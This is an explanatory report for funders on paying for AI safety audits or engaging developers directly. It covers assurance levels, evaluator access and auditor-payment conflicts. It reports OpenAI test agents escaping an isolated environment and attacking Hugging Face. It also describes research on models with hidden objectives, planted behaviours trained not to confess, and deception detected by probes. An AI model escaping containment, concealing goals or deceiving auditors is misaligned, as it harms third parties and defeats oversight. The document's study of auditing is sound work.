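# Paying for AI safety oversight: independent auditors or direct work with developers

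## The choice facing a funder, and who is involved

AI safety oversight means checking whether the companies that build advanced AI models understand and contain the dangers of those models. The companies do most of this checking themselves, and governments do a little. Since about 2022, a small field of independent organisations, funded largely by donations, has also grown up to do it. A philanthropist or investor who wants AI companies to behave more safely can pay outsiders to examine the companies, or deal with the companies directly by giving them money, buying their shares or joining their boards.

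*Developers* are companies that train advanced models or substantially extend what an existing model can do. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the best known. A bank or hospital that only runs a developer's model is not a developer, although it has good reason to care how the developer behaves.

### What outsiders cannot see

A developer knows how it trained a model, what its tests found, which safeguards are switched on and which unreleased models its staff already use. Outsiders mostly see the finished product and whatever the company publishes. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a long proposal for outside audits of these companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that published test results rarely reveal the exact test conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. They expect non-public information to matter more over time. Developers may keep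 their most dangerous systems in-house, and they sometimes have a sound reason not to publish what they know, since a detailed account of how a model could help with a biological weapon would help someone trying to make one.

The people who lack this information also bear much of the risk. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a platform where other developers store and share models. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI isolated the test. Hundreds of agents eventually joined the attack, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

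Brundage and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on the developer's own checks. First, people who have worked together on a model tend to share assumptions, and may lack the expertise to foresee every way it could do harm outside the company. Second, the company profits from releasing the model, so a safety team that finds a problem a week before launch has to ask its own employer to lose money. Customers also have no reason to reward a developer that pays for precautions if they cannot tell it from a careless one that makes the same claims.

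Several of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The developers have accepted at least part of it, though. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that executives of six large AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House document in 2026 that promises work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The remaining difficulty is practical, since developers lack credibility and outsiders usually have it but lack the developers' access.

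### Audits, evaluations and direct engagement

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Researchers typically give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. They may want to know whether it can break into a computer network, or whether it lies about having finished a task.

An *audit* is broader than an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues use a general definition, in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. In a *third-party audit* of a developer, an outside body with access to non-public information verifies the developer's safety claims and practices against a stated standard. This can include an evaluation. If a developer claims that its model will not help a user write malicious code, an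 evaluator can try to make the model do so. An auditor would also want to know whether the tested version is the one now on sale, and what the company did the last time a safeguard failed.

People often use "evaluation" and "audit" interchangeably in public discussion, and a funder that pays for evaluations may believe it has bought audits. As of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues judged that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist for advanced AI. The closest examples they found were a handful of reviews that reached the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

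*Direct engagement* means that the funder deals with the developer itself. The funder may make a grant with conditions, invest, take or fill a board seat, or press management as a shareholder. The funder does not have to involve an outside examiner, and what it learns usually stays private.

### First, second and third parties

Auditors in other industries sort checks by who carries them out and for whom. ANSI's *1st 2nd 3rd party audits explained*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute, sets out the usual scheme:

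- A first-party audit is an organisation's examination of itself. A developer's own safety team does this when it tests a model before release.
- A second-party audit is a customer's or business partner's examination of a supplier. A bank might inspect the developer whose model it plans to put in front of its customers.
- A third-party audit comes from an independent body with no direct relationship to customer or supplier. The nearest AI example is the series of reviews that METR, a nonprofit described below, has published of Anthropic's risk reports, the company's own written arguments about how dangerous its models are and how it contains the danger.

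An investor that sends experts to examine a developer before buying shares comes closest to a second party. The review may be thorough, but the investor has a stake in the findings and no duty to make them public.

AI researchers do not use the labels "second-party" and "third-party" consistently. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, classes evaluators under contract as second-party and reserves "third-party" for independent ones. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) applies "third-party" to anyone outside the team that designs, builds and deploys the system, which would seem to include a colleague from another department. A developer's announcement of "third-party testing" may therefore mean quite different things. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, charges companies for its consulting so as not to subsidise them, according to its policy page *We are committed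 to transparency*. That work is second-party under the first paper's definition but third-party under the second's. It is safer to ask separately whether the examiner is outside the company and who pays for the work.

Most AI rules still rely on self-assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found self-assessment in 90 of the 136 provisions it catalogued, while 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions offered a choice and were counted in both figures.

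### Who is involved

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Its founder, Beth Barnes, faced a version of the funder's choice herself. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she left OpenAI in 2022 after working on safety there for three years, partly because she believed a neutral third party should develop evaluations and partly because she felt that arguing for safety would go better from outside. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models.

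Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. It started on philanthropic money, including a start-up grant listed in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research*. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission written into its charter. Apollo Research (2026) explained that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. It raised money from investors to build safety products, and it reserved two seats on its future board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. A funder can now invest in an evaluator much as it might invest in a developer, which raises the same questions about board seats and profit.

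Transluce is a nonprofit that builds AI-backed tools for examining other AI systems and publishes many of them for anyone to use. It reported on its fundraising page that about 20% of its funding was earned revenue. It also helped found the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators that sets minimum conditions for independent testing.

Commercial assessors are newer to the field. Anthropic directly pays the consulting firm Accenture to be its first embedded evaluator, an outside assessor that works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and both have tested models before release. The UK institute also helps fund METR. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the whole field consists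 of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs pooled funds. The Audacious Project, a funding collaborative housed at the conference organisation TED, gave METR its first large institutional support. This was part of about $38 million for RAND and METR to develop tests of advanced models and run them before the models are released (RAND, 2024). Mission-driven investors want or will accept a financial return, but they choose companies partly for their effect on the world. Macroscopic Ventures, which also makes grants, invested in Apollo's 2026 funding round.

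### Where the money goes now

Philanthropic spending on AI safety is rising steeply. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, keeps a digest of the funders. The November 2026 version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) warns that many of its figures are best guesses from public information and that some money may be counted twice. The figures cover all AI safety work, and audits and evaluations are only part of it.

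| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |

The OpenAI Foundation, listed in the third row of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, so an evaluator that accepts its grants is taking money tied to a company it may have to examine.

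Most philanthropic money goes to groups outside the developers. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, went to an independent research organisation. No general rule excludes companies. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance invited applicants from industry, academia and nonprofits, but it described typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year, which is very little money for a leading developer.

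Developers pay for their own safety work out of revenue and investors' money, and they have a lot of both. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that OpenAI raised $110 billion in early 2026. That was about 110 times what Coefficient Giving expected to give to AI safety in the whole year. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic expects to put at least $1 billion into AI safety over five years, an average of $200 million a year. A $2 million grant would add 1% to one year of that spending, but it would have covered 18% of the $11 million that Transluce set out to raise for a year's work.

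Philanthropists now rarely fund leading developers directly. The best-known case is Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, which was then a small nonprofit. A funder who wants to deal directly with a developer today is more likely to do so as one of many investors or shareholders.

Evaluators should not necessarily get every extra dollar. METR reported in its *Updates* in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, yet Barnes has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers. If skilled people are scarcer than money, a larger grant will increase the amount of examination only slowly.

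### What each route is meant to buy

A funder who pays for audits is buying information that other people can believe, but someone has to act on it. A customer might take its business elsewhere, an insurer might raise a premium, a regulator might open an inquiry, or the developer's own staff might respond after learning that a safeguard they trusted does not work. A developer that expects an audit may also fix its weak points beforehand. This approach therefore depends on auditors having access and the freedom to publish, and on an audience with some power over the company.

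Direct engagement is meant to influence the developer's decisions. A director can vote against a release or ask for a delay. A large investor can make its money conditional on a safety measure, and a grant can pay for a research team that the company would not otherwise have hired. This can all happen privately, without a regulator or customer acting as an intermediary. But the funder depends on the developer's goodwill, or on having something the developer doesn't want to lose. An investor also comes to share the company's interest in growth.

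A funder can combine the two, for example by making a yearly outside audit a condition of investing in a developer. A board seat would make the audit more useful, because Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to give the full report to the company's board and executives, while outsiders may see only a summary or a redacted version. A director who cares about safety would then be among the few people able to act on all of it. But a funder that owns shares in a developer could have a conflict of interest if it also pays that developer's auditor. METR applies its own restriction to employees, refusing donations made by, or at the direction of, people who work for the leading AI companies.

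Either route succeeds when a developer does something safer that it would not otherwise have done. The second condition is the harder one to meet. An audit that recommends better monitoring gets no credit if the developer's engineers had already scheduled it. If a grant pays for a safety team that the developer would have funded anyway, it in effect pays for whatever the company does with the money it saves. Published reports, signed pledges and board seats are means to an end, and a funder can obtain all of them without changing any of the developer's decisions.

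The test also shows a tension in the case for audits. Brundage and colleagues want audits partly to improve safety and partly to let customers and investors adopt AI with more confidence. An audit that confirms a developer's claims may increase that confidence without changing the developer's conduct. For a funder whose aim is safety, that is a modest result, and a bad one if the audit was shallow and the new customers relied on it.

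## What an outside audit examines and how sure it can be

Suppose a developer releases a new model and says it followed its own release rule. The rule requires the safety team to test whether the model can help with cyberattacks, the score to stay below a threshold, and a named executive to sign off before launch. Nobody outside the company can check any of this by using the product. An auditor's job is to find out whether the developer's statement is true and to tell readers how far they can rely on the audit's answer. A funder can easily overlook the second task, but it matters because two auditors may reach the same favourable conclusion about the same company after very different amounts of work, such as a week of reading documents or a year in its offices.

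### Choosing the claims and the standard

An audit starts with a list of claims to test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, behaviour the developer did not intend, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's interactions with AI systems, such as emotional dependence. They judged that developers' published policies fully cover only the third of these, information security. An audit that tests a company only against its own policies will therefore have the same gaps as those policies.

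The auditor also needs a standard, a written description of what counts as good enough. AI does not yet have an agreed standard with enough detail, so auditors usually use the developer's *safety framework*, a published policy for keeping catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. Twelve companies had one by May 2025, according to Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, proposes *compliance reviews*, in which an outsider checks whether a company does what its framework promises. An adequacy review would assess whether those promises are enough to contain the risk. In the invented case, a compliance reviewer checks that the team ran the cyberattack test and that the executive signed. A company whose threshold is too weak can still pass this review, because only an adequacy review would check whether the threshold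 is in the right place.

Many promises are too vague to check. Homewood and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 framework, which says the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, a promise it could keep without ever consulting anyone. They suggest replacing such lines with conditions that trigger an action, and breaking each broad aim into *controls*, specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. If the aim is to keep a model's safety argument accurate after launch, the controls might include two named staff members who monitor it, a quarterly review of possible threats and a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls. Writing controls takes time and money, and a rigid list can make it harder for a company to respond to a new danger.

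The standard can also change between reviews. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's framework committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic released a substantially different version in February 2026, and by July its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. Conduct that breaks one version may comply with the next, so a reviewer has to state which version applied. The framework now has a section on external review, and since April Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's governing bodies, request reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

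### Scope and evidence

The auditor and the developer next agree on the scope. It might be a single model, the whole system (including its filters, its instructions and the tools it can use), or the company. A narrow scope is cheaper and easier to finish, but it also lets a company technically keep a commitment while leaving the real risk unexamined. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own methods and to be free to widen the scope if they find something troubling. They also recommend that auditors write down their tests and pass marks before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust the criteria to fit the outcome.

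Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers, and each would add something different in the invented case:

- Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows that the executive has the authority to stop a release.
- Procedural evidence, such as approval emails and internal reports, includes the signed form.
- Operational evidence comes from interviews and from watching people work. An engineer might mention that the executive signed before the results came in.
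- Technical evidence includes system logs and access to the model, with which the auditor can run the cyberattack test again.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, distinguishes between confirming a developer's test results and trying to reach the same answer by other methods. To confirm a result, an assessor might repeat the test, examine whether it measures the right thing, or check whether the safety conclusion follows from the evidence. Repeating a test can expose scoring errors, or a model whose answers change with small changes in wording. It will not reveal that the test is badly designed, such as a hacking exercise that measures skill at puzzles but is a poor guide to real attacks. The Forum also concedes that documentation describes how the company designed a safeguard to work, which may differ from how it performs in practice.

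Interviews can fill some of that gap, but staff do not always speak freely. They may fear retaliation, worry about the legal risk of breaching confidentiality agreements, or doubt that anything will change. Those who hold shares could also lose money if a launch is delayed. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys and protection for whistleblowers. They also warn that a review on a fixed date encourages people to behave well just for the review.

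### Corrections, the report and its expiry date

The developer sees the draft findings before the auditor publishes them. It can correct factual errors, supply evidence that the auditor missed and respond to the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to record these responses so that readers can see what the company disputed, and they would send unresolved disagreements to arbitration. This review is fair to the company and improves accuracy, since outsiders do misread internal documents, but it also gives the company a chance to press for softer wording.

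The audit report should state the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning and the recommended fixes. It should also list what the auditor left out and why. A reader will judge an auditor who skipped the security systems for lack of time differently from one who skipped them because the company refused access.

A bad finding does not have to delay anything. Homewood and colleagues describe responses ranging from carrying on as before to holding back certain releases until the company complies in every area. They advise companies that choose to delay releases to define in advance which actions they would hold back. For a funder, a developer's commitment to act on findings may matter as much as the quality of the audit, since a developer that has promised nothing can launch on schedule despite a critical report.

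Conclusions also go out of date. A developer can relax a filter or give a model access to a new tool within days after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to name the model version and safety settings each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion to lapse when those change. Auditors might examine what changes slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, return after a major release or incident, and rely on automated monitoring for the rest. Nobody has yet settled how large a change should cancel a conclusion.

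### Four levels of assurance

In the cheapest review that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm would check organisation charts and board minutes against the company's safety framework as written. The company would announce that a review had taken place and would not delay anything. Both this company and one that had opened its logs and offices to reviewers for months could truthfully say they had undergone a third-party compliance review.

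Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show the difference. They published the scheme in January 2026 alongside the launch of AVERI, a nonprofit institute founded by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief. AVERI promotes audits and plans some pilots, but Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it does not aim to become the regular auditor. At the lowest level, auditors mostly test a model through its API, the connection that lets outside software send it requests. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) compares this level to the outside evaluations that AI companies already use.

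| Level | Typical work | Can detect | Can miss | Who does it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; API testing, some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between paperwork and practice; anything the company hides | One evaluation organisation or a small team | $300,000 to $600,000 |
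| 2 (moderate) | Months; some access to model internals, decision records, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud | Accredited organisations under a lead auditor | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training | Sabotaged monitoring tools; collusion between several parties | Several accredited auditors, with an oversight body that can inspect their work | Several million dollars a year |
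| 4 (very high) | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several independent teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are rough guesses, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. If they are about right, $3 million would pay for five to ten audits at level 1 or at most three at level 2, and it might not cover one year at level 3. The main difference is between levels 2 and 3. At levels 1 and 2, the auditor can catch mistakes and carelessness but has to assume that the company is not actively lying.

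Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When they wrote, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 later that year, if significant investment began soon. Some of the obstacles are technical, such as the lack of reliable records of how a company has used its computing power. A funder could therefore pay for research that makes stronger audits possible as well as for audits themselves.

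A high assurance level means that the auditor is confident in its findings, not that the company is safe. An auditor could be very confident that a developer's safeguards are poor.

### One claim at three levels

In the invented case, an auditor at level 1 would ask for the release rule, the test results and the signed approval, speak to a few senior people and run some cyberattack tests through the API. If nothing looked wrong, the auditor could report that the paperwork matches the company's statement and that several weeks of testing found no ability above the threshold. But the auditor would largely be taking the company's word that the safety team had not tested a weaker version of the model, or run the test five times and filed the lowest score.

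At level 2, the auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests and read the release checklist and the record of the decision. The auditor would interview the people who ran the tests as well as the executive who approved the launch, and would compare statistical fingerprints of the tested model and the one on sale to check that they match. An auditor who did all this could say that the company followed its rule for this release. Brundage and colleagues give nearly the same statement as their example of a level 2 conclusion. This conclusion rests on the assumptions that the sampled records are typical and that nobody forged them.

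An auditor at level 3 would already be inside the company when the executive made the decision. Records of computing use would help show whether the developer had trained another large model without mentioning it. The auditor could then say that the company had followed the rule for this model and every other major model it built, including those only its staff use. Even so, Brundage and colleagues would not expect people to rely on that conclusion when the stakes are very high if they believe the company would take any chance to cheat.

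### The case for looking inside the model

Most outside evaluators still work by sending a model questions and reading its answers, which researchers call black-box access. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word. With white-box access, an evaluator can read the model's *weights* (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), watch its *activations* (the intermediate values it computes as it runs) and train it further.

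In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability and less likely to report one that the model lacks. Some of this gain doesn't require access to the model's internals. A product's safeguards can hide what the model can do by blocking a tester's requests, and the developer can solve this by supplying a version without them. Evaluators also need enough time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Deeper access also carries risks, since a tester who studies a model's safety filters learns how to get past them, and that knowledge could leak.

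Models that conceal something provide the strongest argument for white-box access. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while a team limited to the API failed (recounted in Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). This was a single experiment on one model, and because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the result does not show how much each helped.

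Other work supports this on narrower problems. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that often found substantial bias in a model's predictions where black-box tests showed little. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers exposed hidden behaviours by retraining a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples, without knowing what normally triggers those behaviours. A developer might be able to offer this kind of access without sharing the whole model. The researchers tested the method in controlled settings and have not yet compared it with other auditing techniques.

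A larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), gave mixed results. Each of its 56 models had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and was trained not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. Its best rate was 58.0%, with a black-box tool in which a second AI model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. They made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from sample conversations, and one of them made the agent much less successful.

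Access is of little use to an investigator who cannot interpret what it reveals. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent sometimes neglected a useful tool or failed to tell a real clue from noise. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger investigator might get more out of the same tools. The most effective tool fed the target model raw text without the usual chat format, which a public chat window doesn't allow. The experiment therefore supports giving auditors special access, but not always access to the weights.

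At these success rates, a clean result can be weak evidence that a model is hiding nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is hiding something, and uses a method that detects such behaviour 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance that the model is hiding something falls only to about 30%.

### What access, data and computing power can replace

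Developers resist giving auditors deep access more than they resist allowing extra questions, so it would help to know whether more questions can make up for less access. Goyal and colleagues tested this with simulated audits. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor, and varied how much of the target model it could see, how many questions it could ask and how large it was, using size as a proxy for computing power. They recorded the probe's best performance for each combination. If a probe with little access and many questions does as well as one with more access and fewer questions, the two resources can substitute for each other on that task.

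In the first task, the probe estimated how unfairly a model treats two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small models that make yes-or-no predictions and defined unfairness as the gap between the average predictions for the two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

More questions and larger probes helped most. With reasonably large probes, going from 4 questions to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the models' internals cut it by 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's answers, so an auditor can measure it by collecting enough of them.

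The second task was to catch a cheating developer. The researchers used 1,500 small models and sometimes replaced a model's real answer with its answer to a different question. They measured the probability that the probe would give a random false response a higher suspicion score than a random honest one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With access to only the final answers, the probe stayed at about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of questions, so more data and computing power did not make up for the lack of access on this task. The result improved as the probe was given more of the model's internals.

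The third task used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The probe had to tell lies from honest replies, and the researchers scored it the same way. Access to the internal layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe trained on 3,000 conversations without access to any internal layers scored 0.90, compared with 0.92 for a probe with one layer and 100 conversations. A probe with one layer and 3,000 conversations scored 0.98.

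Those scores fell sharply on unfamiliar kinds of lies. The researchers trained the probes on models they had instructed to deceive. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on that kind of lie and 0.67 on kinds they had not seen, and in some cases they did no better than chance. More data often made the results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too, perhaps because the probes had learned the quirks of their training examples. A real auditor will not know in advance what form a model's deception might take.

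The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs each, and in all three tasks the researchers knew the right answers and could train the probes on them. The experiment is good evidence that the most useful resource depends on the claim being tested, but its exact exchange rates probably won't carry over to the largest commercial models. "Access" here meant seeing a model's internal signals. The researchers did not vary access to weights, training data or company records, so the results don't apply to claims about company conduct, such as whether an executive signed a form before launch.

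A funder can pay for more questions, computing power and researchers, but only the developer can grant access to its systems. A grant can therefore directly improve a fairness audit. If the aim is to catch a company that manipulates its answers, however, the same grant may achieve nothing until the company agrees to give that access.

### Why a clean model test says little about the company

An evaluator may test a model thoroughly and correctly find nothing wrong with it, even though the company that built it is still dangerous. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for wrongly judging the whole by one of its parts, and they consider it a common problem in AI audits.

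An auditor who examines only a developer's public products cannot assess how the company's own staff use AI. Developers also have unfinished models, variants for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were under test at OpenAI, so a perfect score for the company's public products would not have shown whether its test environment could contain the agents.

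How dangerous a model is depends partly on how it is deployed. It may refuse a harmful request in a chat window but carry out the same task in pieces once a developer connects it to other software and lets it work for hours. But good monitoring can make a worrying model fairly safe to use. An auditor therefore has to examine the whole system under realistic conditions.

Security needs a separate examination because a company can protect its public service well and still leave the computers that store its model's weights exposed. Thieves who copied the weights could run the model without the filters that the evaluator tested. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading developers have lost research secrets to theft.

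An auditor also uses records and interviews to examine how the company makes decisions, including whether managers overruled the safety team, whether anyone has the power to stop a launch, and whether staff cut corners as a deadline approaches. A model's answers cannot show these things. The findings affect how far the auditor should trust the test results, since staff under deadline pressure may have produced them.

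Different organisations suit different parts of an audit. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine high-risk oversight regimes, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. They recommended that government bodies take a direct part in tests that look inside models, because the information is so sensitive. They thought private auditors under public oversight could handle governance, security and black-box testing more efficiently. They based this on how other industries divide the work, and did not measure which arrangements perform best.

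Homewood and colleagues found a similar split among private reviewers. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo know advanced AI well but, as of 2025, had no experience of compliance reviews. The large accounting firms had plenty of that experience but knew very little about advanced AI. Homewood and colleagues suggest that an accounting firm lead the review and hire an evaluator for the technical work. If a funder pays only for the evaluator's examination of the model, someone else will have to pay for the examination of the company.

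## Who pays the auditor, and what payment does to the findings

In most industries that use outside auditors, the audited company chooses the auditor and pays the bill. This *auditee-pays* arrangement creates a conflict of interest even if nobody offers a bribe. An auditor who reports a serious failing may lose next year's contract, and other companies may hear that this auditor is difficult. A lenient auditor will find it easier to get work. Customers, regulators and the public rely on the report, but they don't pay for it or have any say in who writes it.

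AI auditing is developing in the same way. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Legislation does not necessarily change this. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance, and this wording leaves the hiring to the developer.

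### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

It is usually hard to prove that payment has distorted an audit, because nobody has taken a second measurement to compare it with. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that included a second measurement, run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

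Since 1996, a court order had required Gujarat's more polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant in the study hired a private auditor, who visited three times, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike them off for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper sampling and analysis would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the numbers. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them.

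The researchers studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half of them under a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study. This was enough to do the work and make a small profit.
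- Engineers from independent colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew that this could happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

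Near the end, the researchers also sent the engineers to a sample of plants under the old system, in which plants hired their own auditors. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit and that 73% were in a narrow band just below it, but the engineers found that 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

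Under the new system, false reports of compliance were about 80% less common. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants they had been assigned than at the plants that paid them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Some misreporting remained at plants under the new system, where auditors placed 39% of the particle readings just below the limit, while the engineers found only 14% in that range.

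More truthful reports also led to less pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how much the readings typically vary). Most of the drop was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

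The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. A truthful report therefore put mainly the worst polluters at risk of these penalties. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

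The experiment tested several changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. If the researchers had only raised the fee, auditors could have pocketed the extra money. If they had only added re-checks, auditors would still have wanted to please the plants that decided whether to rehire them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers introduced it for all the assigned auditors at once, so they had no comparison group for it.

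There was also tentative evidence that re-checks improve reporting on their own. Audit firms that had recently been re-checked reported more accurately at plants under the old system. This matters to funders because they can pay for re-checks without changing who hires the auditor.

### What AI auditing could copy

AI auditing could adopt much of this design. An independent body could choose the auditor, pay a flat fee that covers the real cost of the work, and hire a second team to repeat a sample of the tests. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money for the auditors' fees, so outside funding can work at least on a small scale. The assignments would probably have to be longer. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year where an auditor first has to learn a client's books, and an AI developer's internal systems are probably at least as hard to learn.

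The largest obstacle is the lack of a measurable quantity. An engineer can compare a particle reading with a legal limit and measure it again ten days later. There is no equivalent measurement for a developer's claim that its models pose a low risk of catastrophe, so two careful auditors could disagree about it, and it might be years before anyone discovered which of them was right. Re-checks and accuracy bonuses therefore suit narrower claims, such as whether a test score can be reproduced or whether the company ran the test it describes. For the broad judgement, an auditor can publish its reasoning so that other experts can look for mistakes.

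The United States also has no AI regulator like Gujarat's. The dirtiest plants there cleaned up because the state could cut off their electricity. An American developer that receives a bad report today mostly risks embarrassment. If a funder copied the payment system without a similar threat, it might get more honest reports but no change in developers' behaviour.

Random assignment works best with many auditors and many companies. The Gujarat study had 42 audit firms in its first year. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and few organisations can examine them, so an AI auditor would know it was likely to audit the same developer again. Getting companies to take part is also hard. Gujarat could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, yet roughly 30% of the plants in the study still didn't submit one in a given year. Most AI developers can decline an audit,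 so an auditor that wants to return has to stay on good terms with them, whoever pays its fee.

### Lessons from financial auditing

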